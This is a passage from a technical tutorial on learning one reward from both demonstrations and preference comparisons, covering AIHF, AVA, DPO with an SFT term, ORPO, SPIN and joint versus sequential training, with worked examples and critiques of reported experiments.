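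5. Measure accuracy on the contrasts before and after the comparison stage. If it falls, add contrasts to the loss and raise $\alpha$ until the fall stops, as long as accuracy on same-policy pairs doesn't suffer.
6. Use each remaining candidate to select responses or train a policy, and have people compare the results. POLAR's ablations show that accuracy alone can miss a real difference.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
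|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is 98% on contrasts but near 50% on same-policy pairs | The model recognises who wrote a response, not how good it is | Use SFT samples as the better responses, or lower $\alpha$ |
| Accuracy is much higher when the preferred response is longer | The model relies on length | Add comparisons in which the shorter response won |
| Reward models from two base models agree on held-out pairs but rank value-laden answers differently | Each has kept preferences from pretraining | Collect comparisons on those questions |
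| A correct answer loses most of its reward when someone rewords it | The model rewards similarity to the demonstrations | Add pairs in which a reworded correct answer beats a wrong answer in the demonstrator's style |

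## Learning one reward from fine-tuning data and preference data

Warm starts and regularisers make demonstrations secondary in a loss designed for comparisons. Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF) instead treats the two datasets equally. It fits one reward to both, and trains the policy on that reward while still fitting it. Li, Zeng and colleagues introduced AIHF in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) because they thought the staged pipeline underused its data and left a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. The ICLR version is titled *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025).

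### The two-level objective

The upper level of AIHF chooses the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$w_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

The lower level defines the policy that appears in the first term:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

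The first term looks like the SFT loss, but its policy must be the best one for the current reward under the drift penalty. Training can therefore make a demonstration more probable only by raising its reward relative to the rewards of the alternatives, and the comparisons constrain these same rewards.

In their October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues weight each term separately, although only the ratio of the weights affects which reward fits best. If the demonstrations have zero weight, the two levels separate, and the method becomes ordinary reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning. Because both terms are averages, counting every demonstration and comparison once requires $w_1 = N_D/N_C$.

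Tuning $\lambda$ to improve the policy also changes the learned reward, because $1/\lambda$ is the demonstrators' assumed rationality. Suppose a team sets $\lambda$ to 0.1 because reinforcement learning works well at that value. This setting assumes that the demonstrators are ten times as rational as the raters, so a tiny reward gap between B and C is enough to explain why they wrote B more often. In the three-response example, with a uniform reference policy, the best joint fit has a gap of only 0.15. That predicts that 54% of raters will prefer B, although 80% did.

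### One iteration

The three-response example is small enough to run the algorithm on by hand. Six demonstrators wrote A, three wrote B and one wrote C, and eight of ten raters preferred B to C. All rewards start at zero, the reference policy is uniform and $\lambda = 1$.

1. **Sample from the policy.** It produces each response a third of the time, or 3.33 times in ten attempts on average.
2. **Update the reward.** Subtracting the samples from the demonstrations gives slopes of 2.67 for A, −0.33 for B and −2.33 for C. The reward model expected the raters to split five to five, so the comparisons add 3 to B's slope and subtract 3 from C's. With a step size of 0.1, the rewards become 0.27, 0.27 and −0.53.
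3. **Update the policy.** The best policy for these rewards produces A and B 41% of the time each and C 18% of the time.

A and B are tied after one iteration, although twice as many people wrote A as B. The second iteration starts to correct this. The policy now produces B more often than the demonstrators did, so the demonstrations lower B's reward almost exactly as much as the comparisons raise it. A's slope is still 1.92. Repeating the steps leads to the joint fit, in which the policy produces A 60%, B 31% and C 9% of the time.

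In the second step, Zeng and colleagues contrast demonstrations with fresh samples from the policy. This removes $\lambda$ from the reward update, so the penalty no longer determines how rational the demonstrators are assumed to be, but the algorithm then only approximates its original objective. For a language model, the third step is a reinforcement-learning run.

Li and colleagues prove that the original algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the reward no longer improve the objective. The proof assumes, among other things, that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters. When each response has its own reward, as in the example, the objective is concave, so a stationary point is the best fit. With a neural network, it may not be. The theorem also doesn't cover whether people would like the resulting policy.

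The policy updates also have to be frequent enough. For the demonstration-only version of the method, Li, Li and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds of sampling with $K$ reward steps each, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{TK}} + \frac{1}{T}.$$

More reward steps shrink only the left-hand term of the bound. The experiment with a separate reward model used a single round, so $T = 1$ and the bound stays above a constant no matter how long the reward model trains. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results in that experiment.

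### Does staging count the evidence twice?

Li and colleagues' main argument against the staged pipeline uses a static model with one prompt and a short list of responses. SFT gives each response a probability equal to its share of the demonstrations, and the logarithms of those probabilities serve as a first reward. The comparisons give a second, separately estimated reward. Reinforcement learning with $\lambda = 1$ then multiplies the SFT probabilities by the exponentiated second reward, which is equivalent to adding the two rewards.

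In the example, demonstrators favoured B over C by 3 to 1 and raters by 4 to 1. Staging multiplies these odds and produces a policy that favours B by 12 to 1. The joint fit adds the counts and gets 11 to 3. If both groups were expressing the same preference with the same amount of noise, the joint answer is clearly better, because estimates of 3 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the same odds don't imply that the odds are 12 to 1.

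Whether this is a mistake depends on why more people wrote B. If they wrote it because it is better, their choices and the raters' are evidence about the same thing, and a learner should pool them. But B and C may be equally good, with B written more often only because its wording is more common. In that case, the SFT model captures how often people write each response, and the raters provide separate information about quality. Multiplying is the right way to combine a base rate with independent evidence, so 12 to 1 would be defensible. Real demonstrations reflect both habit and quality, and we can't tell from the counts how much they reflect each.

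Another, more practical defence of staging is that developers usually want the policy to produce the best response more often than people do, rather than to reproduce human odds. Doubling every reward gap makes the policy choose high-reward responses more consistently, as lowering $\lambda$ would. A team that finds odds of 12 to 1 too extreme can raise $\lambda$. In this example, a $\lambda$ of 6.9 brings the staged odds down to 11 to 3, although the team would have to solve the joint problem to know to choose that value.

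Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help with A, which no rater saw, because the preference data doesn't determine A's score under the second reward. If the reward model scores A halfway between B and C, the staged policy at $\lambda = 1$ produces A and B equally often. This arbitrary score erases the demonstrators' two-to-one preference for A over B. In the joint fit, the demonstrations determine A's reward, which seems a stronger reason to fit the two datasets together than avoiding the double counting.

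AIHF can also count demonstrations twice if the reference policy is an SFT model trained on the same demonstrations. The reward then measures the difference from a model that already favours B by 3 to 1. A reward gap of $\ln 4$ fits the comparisons best, but it would raise the policy's odds to 12 to 1. Odds of 3 to 1 still fit the demonstrations best, so the best overall fit is somewhere between the two.

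| Method, with $\lambda = 1$ | Policy's odds of B over C |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 3.0 |
| Comparisons alone | 4.0 |
| Both, staged | 12.0 |
| Both, joint, uniform reference policy | 3.7 |
| Both, joint, SFT model as reference policy | 8.6 |

The last row is the most relevant for language models, because nobody would start from a policy that picks tokens at random. Using a pretrained model as the reference would avoid the repetition, but its samples would be much worse, so the reward model would learn less from comparisons with them.

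### Does pooling reduce variance?

Li and colleagues describe the joint policy as a weighted average of the policies each dataset would give alone, and argue that it therefore varies less from sample to sample than the staged policy. When there are only two possible responses, the joint policy is exactly a weighted average. If $n$ people demonstrate and $m$ people compare, the joint estimate of a response's probability is the share of all $n + m$ choices that went to that response.

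With three responses, the weights depend on the answer. The joint probability of B in the example is

$$p_B = \frac{10}{35} \times 0.30 + \frac{25}{35} \times 0.32 = 0.314.$$

The first share, 0.30, comes from the demonstrations. The second is the raters' 80% applied to the 40% of the probability that B and C have between them. The ten comparisons have a weight of $10/0.4 = 25$, where the 0.4 is itself part of the solution. If B and C together had only 10% of the probability, the weight would be 100. The weights therefore vary with the data, so the usual formula for the variance of a weighted average doesn't apply. The comparisons also leave A undetermined, so they don't imply a complete policy to average.

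The conclusion mostly holds, but for a different reason. In large samples, maximum likelihood estimates get more precise with more independent data, as long as the model is correct. But how much precision the staged method loses depends on the sizes of the datasets. Suppose there are two responses and people choose the better one 75% of the time, both when writing and when comparing. The staged method adds two estimates of the same reward gap, so halving the sum makes the comparison with the joint estimate fair. With 5,050 demonstrations and 5,050 comparisons, both the halved estimate and the joint one have a standard error of 0.023, so pooling doesn't improve precision. With 10,000 demonstrations and 100 comparisons, the joint estimate still has a standard error of 0.023, but the halved one has 0.116, because it gives 100 noisy judgments as much weight as 10,000 demonstrations.

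This supports Zeng and colleagues' claim that AIHF is better at handling datasets of very different sizes. It also shows that averaging the losses and setting $w_1 = 1$ loses much of this advantage, and that if demonstrators and raters want different things, more data only makes the joint estimate a more precise compromise between them.

### Experiments with AIHF

Li and colleagues tested AIHF on Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They report that it beat the standard pipeline and DPO, especially when high-quality preference data was limited. They also varied the ratio of demonstrations to comparisons, because fitting the reward to both should help most when one is scarce.

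The Pythia experiments are a weak test of combining two sources, because the demonstrations were the preferred responses from the preference dataset. Unlike a separate set of human-written answers, they couldn't expose the reward model to behaviour that no policy had produced, and they couldn't conflict with the judgments of the raters, who had already approved them. AIHF used the same responses in a new way, as examples that should score higher than the policy's own samples. That could still be useful, but it is closer to extracting more from comparisons than to adding demonstrations.

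Another reward model scored the trained policies. It can measure improvement cheaply and consistently, but a policy may score well by matching that model's biases, so people need to confirm the results.

The test of different values of $w_1$ used Direct AIHF, a variant that trains the policy without a separate reward model. Its demonstration term directly raises the probability of the demonstrated text. In the two-level version, that term affects the policy through a reward network and a reinforcement-learning run, so the best $w_1$ for one version may not suit the other.

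#### Mistral 7B

In the Mistral experiments, which the tutorial describes in more detail, the demonstrations came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by a commercial language model. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. No person wrote the demonstrations or judged the responses, so these experiments provide little evidence about how human writers and raters complement each other. Zeng and colleagues compared AIHF with several methods that use one or both datasets, and AIHF did best overall.

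Most of the tests of these policies measure knowledge and reasoning, with questions about science, common sense, school mathematics and popular misconceptions. Training on preferences affects these skills only indirectly, so a policy could become much more polite, or much better at declining dangerous requests, with hardly any change in its score. The 7B results therefore suggest that joint training didn't damage the model's abilities and may have improved them slightly, but they provide little evidence about whether people would prefer its answers.

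The reward models offer a more direct test. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench's response pairs that each model ranks correctly.

| Reward model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 37.4 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, comparisons only | 95.1 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| AIHF, both sources | 94.4 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 72.6 |

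The AIHF reward model has the highest average, but nearly all of its advantage over Bradley-Terry comes from the reasoning category. It is slightly worse in both chat categories and about level on safety. DPO's implicit reward is a poor baseline because it scores below the 50% expected from guessing in two categories.

Both reward models started from a checkpoint already trained with SFT on UltraChat, so the Bradley-Terry model also had the demonstrations, in the usual staged way. The 7.5-point gain in reasoning over Bradley-Terry therefore suggests that keeping demonstrations in the reward loss can add something that a demonstration-trained checkpoint doesn't provide. UltraChat's answers may have been more reliable than the Mistral model's on reasoning problems, which would make the contrasts between them more useful for reasoning than for chat.

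For this test, however, Zeng and colleagues generated the worse half of each contrast from the SFT model in advance and trained the reward model on the combined data. They didn't update the policy between reward updates. The table is evidence that mixing contrasts with comparisons helps, which takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the alternating algorithm is worth the compute it needs.

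### Rewards from SFT data alone

If a joint reward beats one learned from comparisons alone, the demonstrations must contain information about quality that SFT didn't extract. Li, Li and colleagues tested this before AIHF by learning rewards from demonstrations without comparisons. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues for such methods more generally, because demonstrations and other kinds of feedback can be richer than binary labels, particularly in personalised or open-ended tasks.

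In one experiment, models were trained on only the preferred responses from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, then tested on which response in unseen pairs they gave a higher probability. The SFT model gave a higher probability to the rejected responses. Two versions of the reward-learning method, one with a separate reward model and one without, gave a higher probability to the preferred responses, although neither had seen a rejected response in training. A plausible reason is that SFT only raises the probability of good text, and this raises the probability of similar bad text too. The reward-based methods also lower the probability of the policy's own samples, which resemble the rejected responses more than the preferred ones.

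To test the version with a separate reward model, the team first ran SFT on all 160,000 preferred responses. They then used an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model to select the 10,000 it scored highest. Starting from the same SFT model, they trained one policy on these by further SFT and another by reward learning. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored the reward-trained policy higher. Although both policies used the selected data, the test is still biased towards reward learning. The selected responses differ from ordinary ones largely in the qualities that the 7-billion-parameter model scores highly, so a method that learns this difference and then maximises it should score well with that model.

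The version without a separate reward model needs less compute, so the team could use it on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. The model's average score on six knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 59.5% to 61.0% in the best run. In that run, scores for truthfulness and school mathematics each rose by more than two points, while the score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by about one. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, further SFT left the average at 37.3%, and the best reward-based run reached 37.7%.

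Li, Li and colleagues attribute part of the gain to refreshing the policy's samples often. The 7B results offer little support for this. Over four passes through the data, sampling ten times averaged 61.03% and sampling twice averaged 61.02%, while sampling 16 times averaged only 60.25%. Over two passes, sampling five times beat sampling once, by 60.71% to 60.32%, but sampling eight times did worse than either. The differences are small enough that chance could explain most of them.

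*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025), which shares two authors with the AIHF paper, returned to the version with a separate reward model and alternated properly between updating the reward and updating the policy. This improved on SFT with the same demonstrations. The tutorial includes results for a similar procedure on UltraChat, starting from a model that had already undergone SFT on that dataset. It reports scores on MT-Bench, which rates 80 multi-turn conversations out of ten.

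| Policy | MT-Bench after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 5.37 | – |
| SPIN, without a separate reward model | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, with a reward model | 6.33 | 6.60 |

The 1.23-point gain came from data the model had already trained on, so SFT had not extracted all the useful information from it. This is better evidence for reward learning than the small gains on knowledge tests, since MT-Bench measures the quality of written answers. SPIN's collapse in its second round may be due to particular training settings, since a second round raised the average in Li, Li and colleagues' 7B experiment. The collapse is therefore not strong evidence for using a separate reward model.

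None of the demonstrations in that experiment came from people either. They came from a stronger language model, whose answers are fairly reliably better than a weaker model's samples, as the contrasts require. If hurried people wrote the demonstrations and a modern policy produced the samples, many of the labels would be wrong.

### AVA

AIHF assigns one reward to each complete response. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposed Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), which learns a normal distribution over the reward for each token. The mean is the estimated reward, and the standard deviation represents the model's uncertainty about it.

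AVA uses a network with two outputs. One is the reward distribution $q$. The other is a value $Q$ for every possible next token, meaning the total reward the model can expect if it writes that token and continues. The policy picks tokens by the Boltzmann formula applied to these values. For each token of a demonstration, training maximises

$$\log \pi(\text{token}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) + \eta \log q(\delta).$$

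The first term is ordinary SFT. The second keeps the reward distribution close to a fixed prior $p$, and $\eta$ weights the third. In the third term, $\delta$ is the value of the current token minus the discounted value of the next one. If the current token has a value of 5.0 and the next has a discounted value of 4.5, the implied reward for the current token is 0.5. The term trains both the reward distribution and the values so that the rewards match $\delta$. Without this term, the reward output would learn nothing from the demonstrations.

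For comparisons, AVA raises the likelihood of the preferred response, lowers that of the rejected one, and adds a term that makes the preferred response's final reward higher.

AVA fits one source at a time, using either the demonstration objective or the comparison objective depending on the type of dataset. Both objectives train the same outputs, so adding them together would presumably give a joint method with a reward for every token, but Cai and colleagues didn't try this.

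They trained reward models with the demonstration objective on the preferred responses alone, which shows how much a reward model can learn without the rejected ones. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs ranked correctly by reward models built on two small language models, GPT-2 and BART.

| Training objective | Harmlessness, GPT-2 / BART | Helpfulness, GPT-2 / BART | Summaries, GPT-2 / BART |
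|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, full pairs | 70.0 / 69.0 | 69.4 / 67.6 | 59.3 / 59.3 |
| AVA, full pairs | 70.3 / 72.3 | 72.4 / 74.8 | 61.8 / 64.3 |
| AVA, preferred responses only | 70.5 / 70.4 | 69.8 / 69.2 | 62.1 / 59.0 |

With half of the data and no rejected responses, AVA beat Bradley-Terry in five of the six columns. This is a remarkable result for demonstrations if the scores are correct, but one of the rows may contain a copying error. Cai and colleagues also tested a variant that used the full pairs but didn't lower the likelihood of rejected responses, and its scores match the bottom row to two decimal places in five of the six columns. Two different training objectives should rarely agree so exactly.

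The higher accuracy also made little difference to trained policies. When Cai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 policies on the full-pair rewards, the AVA and Bradley-Terry policies tied in 97% of judgments on helpfulness and 82% on harmlessness. On harmlessness, AVA won 9.2% and lost 9.1%. They differed more on summaries, where AVA won 18.5% and lost 15.2%.

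## Adding a demonstration term to losses without a separate reward model

AIHF keeps a reward model and a policy in memory and runs reinforcement learning between reward updates. Many teams avoid this by training only the policy, with one loss for both comparisons and demonstrations.

### The reward inside a policy

With a drift penalty of $\lambda$, the best policy for a reward $r$ gives each response the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\lambda) / Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

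$$r(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and the log-ratio on the right gives that reward up to a constant for each prompt. This log-ratio is the policy's implied reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

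Training the policy on this loss also fits a reward to the comparisons.

Li and colleagues derive a version for both sources, Direct AIHF, by dropping AIHF's requirement that the policy be optimal for a separate reward. Both likelihoods then depend only on the policy, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big].$$

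If the networks could represent any reward and any policy, this loss would have the same optimum as AIHF, because a policy is always optimal for its own implied reward. In the three-response example, it again gives A 60%, B 31% and C 9%. In practice, AIHF also trains its policy on the policy's own samples. This method trains the policy only on stored responses, so the probability of all other text depends on how the network generalises.

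### How a preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implied rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example in which the reference model assigns responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the only comparison is between a and b, with a preferred. The loss is zero whenever b has zero probability, even if the policy produces c, the worst response, half the time. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) has a similar example in which the response that nobody compared ends up with a probability of 80%.

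The loss permits the outcomes in these examples, but training doesn't necessarily produce them. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on this one pair would always make response *a* more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can fail to do so because responses share features.

Suppose a model has one internal number for how much it agrees with the user. Each unit of increase adds 1 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". Raters prefer "No" to "Never". Increasing the number widens the gap between those two in the right direction, so DPO increases it, although this also favours "Yes". With $\lambda = 1$ and an SFT model that says "No" 90% of the time, the results are:

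| Increase | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss | Implied reward of "No" | Implied reward of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | 1% | 29% | 0.31 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.13 | −1.29 | 2.71 |

The DPO loss alone doesn't stop the probability of "No" from falling, but adding an SFT term on "No" with a weight of 1 stops the fall at 80%. The term works because the level of an implied reward is meaningful, unlike that of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. Probabilities sum to 1, so if the preferred response falls below its reference probability, some other response must rise above its own. By keeping the preferred response likely, the SFT term leaves less probability for responses that nobody compared.

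Razin and colleagues observed this failure in real models, in training runs that each used a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" became much more likely. They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so lowering the probability of the worse refusal also lowered that of the better one.

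Adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar, by a measure computed from the model's hidden states, led to more refusals than adding the term did. A team with this problem should therefore check how similar the responses in its pairs are before tuning $w$. The fall in probability can be harmless, since the probability may go to equally good responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found the fall on test data.

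### The SFT term as pessimism

Liu and colleagues arrived at the same loss from the problem of over-optimisation, where a policy exploits errors in a learned reward. Their method evaluates each policy under the reward that is least favourable to it relative to a baseline policy, with a penalty for rewards that fit the comparisons badly. It then selects the policy that does best on this test:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \; \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y) - r(x, y_0) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparisons}}(r).$$

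Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ from the baseline, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. If nobody has compared a response, assigning it a very low reward doesn't worsen the fit, so a policy that relies on that response does badly.

Under the paper's conditions, the maximum and minimum can swap places. For a fixed reward, the best policy then earns $\lambda \log Z(x)$ after the drift penalty. Subtracting the baseline's reward, written as an implied reward, cancels $\log Z(x)$ and leaves

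$$-\eta\lambda \log \pi(y_0 \mid x)$$

plus a constant. This is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses, with weight $\eta\lambda$. The DPO loss takes the place of the comparison loss. Liu and colleagues also explain why tuning $\lambda$ can't do the same job: in DPO it changes the size of each example's gradient but not its direction, while the SFT term changes the direction.

They prove that, with $N$ comparisons, the resulting policy falls short of any policy the data covers by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is among the candidates and lies between 0 and some $R$, and that the comparisons also cover the baseline. Swapping the maximum and minimum requires a kind of convexity that holds for linear rewards but not, in general, for neural networks.

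The bound is also very loose, because it contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$. With $R = 5$ and 60,000 comparisons, it exceeds 50, although no policy can fall short by more than 5. I think the theorem is a good explanation of why an SFT term helps, but not a guide to how much it helps.

### How much the term helps

Liu and colleagues used the preferred responses as the baseline, so the SFT term reused the comparison data. They trained a Mistral model on about 60,000 prompts and a Gemma model on about 7,000 comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the version with the SFT term to plain DPO in 56% of judgments for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 judgments and has a standard error of about four percentage points.

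*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same loss on Llama 3. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 questions against GPT-4's own. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, with SFT term | Raw, DPO | Raw, with SFT term |
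|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (Liu and colleagues) | 21.2% | 23.3% | 17.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 7B (Liu and colleagues) | 15.4% | 15.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3 8B (Yuan and colleagues) | 24.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% | 21.9% |

The term never made results worse, but the gains were small. Yuan and colleagues also chose the weight by its AlpacaEval score, so the gain they report may be slightly too high. Their own change to DPO, which ignores the reference model on pairs where it gives the worse response a higher probability, raised the two rates to 28.8% and 28.5%. By contrast, the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of language models, describes an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 as crucial for performance.

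These weights are hard to compare with the source weight $w$ in a joint likelihood. Yuan and colleagues tried values up to 0.5 and found 0.03 best. At 0.5, the SFT term about equalled the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted SFT loss was about 1.4. This is plausible for one token but far too low for a whole response, so they presumably averaged over tokens. For a 300-token response, 0.03 then corresponds to a $w$ of 0.0001. At that weight, the demonstrations act as a mild regulariser and count far less than the comparisons.

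As in AIHF's Pythia experiments, reusing preferred responses as demonstrations also means that the term adds no new behaviour.

### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, reverse the emphasis by starting from the SFT loss and adding a small preference term. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, trains a pretrained model in one stage, with no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x) - \kappa \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{1 - P(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{1 - P(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

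$P$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, and its log-odds replace the reward. If $P$ is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the other, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the preference term is 0.51 before weighting by $\kappa$, which was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main experiments. The team added the preference term because SFT on preferred responses alone also made the rejected ones more likely.

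The 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 6.4% of AlpacaEval 2.0 judgments after training with ORPO on the UltraFeedback comparisons, against 0.8% after SFT and then DPO. The two-stage baselines may have been badly tuned, since the Llama 2 baseline produced text that the researchers couldn't evaluate. A Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 11.3%, close to the 11.0% of Zephyr, a public Mistral model trained with SFT and DPO. This suggests that one training stage can match two with fewer resources. But ORPO uses the preferred responses in its comparisons as demonstrations, so a team with a separate set of demonstrations would have to add another SFT term.

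### SPIN

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) replaces the SFT term with demonstration contrasts. In each round of the method, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to each demonstration's prompt. The next policy then trains on

$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right),$$

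where $y$ is the demonstration. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the winner and the previous policy as the reference.

Chen and colleagues prove that the process settles only when the policy matches the demonstrators' distribution $p$, so SPIN alone can't target anything beyond that distribution. But a single round can overshoot it. If training runs to the optimum, the new policy is proportional to $\pi_t\,(p/\pi_t)^{1/\lambda}$. If the demonstrators write A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and the starting policy is uniform, $\lambda = 1$ reproduces those shares. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the new policy writes A 99.9% of the time. Stopping early limits the overshoot.

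SPIN raised the starting model's average score on six knowledge and reasoning tests from 58.1 to 63.2, using 50,000 UltraChat dialogues the model had already seen, while further SFT brought no improvement. SPIN's score roughly matched that of DPO with 62,000 additional comparisons.

Adding the DPO loss on real comparisons gives Self-Play AIHF. In Li and colleagues' experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, Self-Play AIHF and Direct AIHF both beat a model trained in stages, but neither beat full AIHF.

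### Joint or sequential training

*From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) still describes SFT followed by DPO as a common industry recipe. The main argument against it is that DPO may erase what the model learned during SFT.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen et al., 2024) proves that, for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT never approaches the lowest weighted sum of the two losses, however long each stage lasts. The paper's alternative, ALRIGHT, does approach it by picking one of the two losses at random for each update. This is limited evidence against the standard pipeline, which runs SFT first. The proof also needs only one unfavourable pair of datasets, and it compares both methods on the weighted sum that joint training minimises.

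The experiments are more persuasive. The team trained Llama 3 8B on instructions with answers by GPT-4 and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, with three different splits between SFT and DPO. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the models' answers to the dataset's own responses 57% to 66% of the time after sequential training, 82% to 88% after training on the weighted sum, and 86% to 88% after training with ALRIGHT. On a broad test of academic knowledge, ALRIGHT was ahead by 1.5 and 2.8 points in two splits and level in the third. Computing both losses at every step increased training time by as much as 58%, while alternating between them added very little.

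ALRIGHT's lead in win rates was 20 to 31 points, depending on the split, and better tuning of the sequential models might narrow it. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) found that a smaller learning rate during SFT improves the model that DPO later produces.

The amount of forgetting also depends on how much the datasets differ. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained models to detect paraphrases, using preferences that closely resembled the SFT labels. Accuracy was 89.9% with SFT alone, 89.5% with DPO alone and 90.1% with SFT followed by DPO. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) ran DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders. Training on harmlessness second cut the average reward margin on helpfulness by 69%, while the opposite order cut the margin on harmlessness by only 24%. Both stages used preferences, so these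 percentages may not carry over to training with SFT and DPO.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists joint training among the remedies for forgetting, along with averaging the weights of models from before and after the preference stage. Merging models didn't work in that paper's tests. For a team with an existing pipeline, the simplest change is to include some batches of demonstrations in the DPO stage. I expect this to help most when the demonstrations teach skills that the comparisons don't test.

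### What a separate reward model provides

A team without a reward model can still score a response by computing its implied reward, but the score is hard to interpret. Suppose the reference model gives the worse of two responses a log-probability 3 higher than the better one, and DPO reduces the gap to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the implied reward is now 2 higher for the better response, but the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the worse one. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that, after DPO, the implied reward and the policy's likelihood rank responses the same way only about half the time. The implied reward also did little better than guessing in the RewardBench comparison with AIHF.

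The implied reward is also poor for choosing among the policy's own samples, because it repeats the policy's mistakes. In the table above, it would pick "Yes" every time. A separate reward model makes mistakes too, but not necessarily the policy's.

Refitting is also harder without a separate reward model. With one, a team can add comparisons that expose a loophole, check the new scores on held-out pairs, and only then train a policy, including one of a different size. DPO requires training another full policy for each trial value of $w$, and reusing its implied reward elsewhere requires running both the policy and its reference model. A reasonable compromise is to train the policy directly and also fit a small Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons, using that model to select responses and spot problems.

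## Finding and handling conflict between demonstrators and raters

Every method described so far, from the joint likelihood to DPO with an SFT term, assumes that demonstrators and raters want the same thing. If they don't, a single reward fitted to data from both may not match what either group wants.

### Noise and conflict

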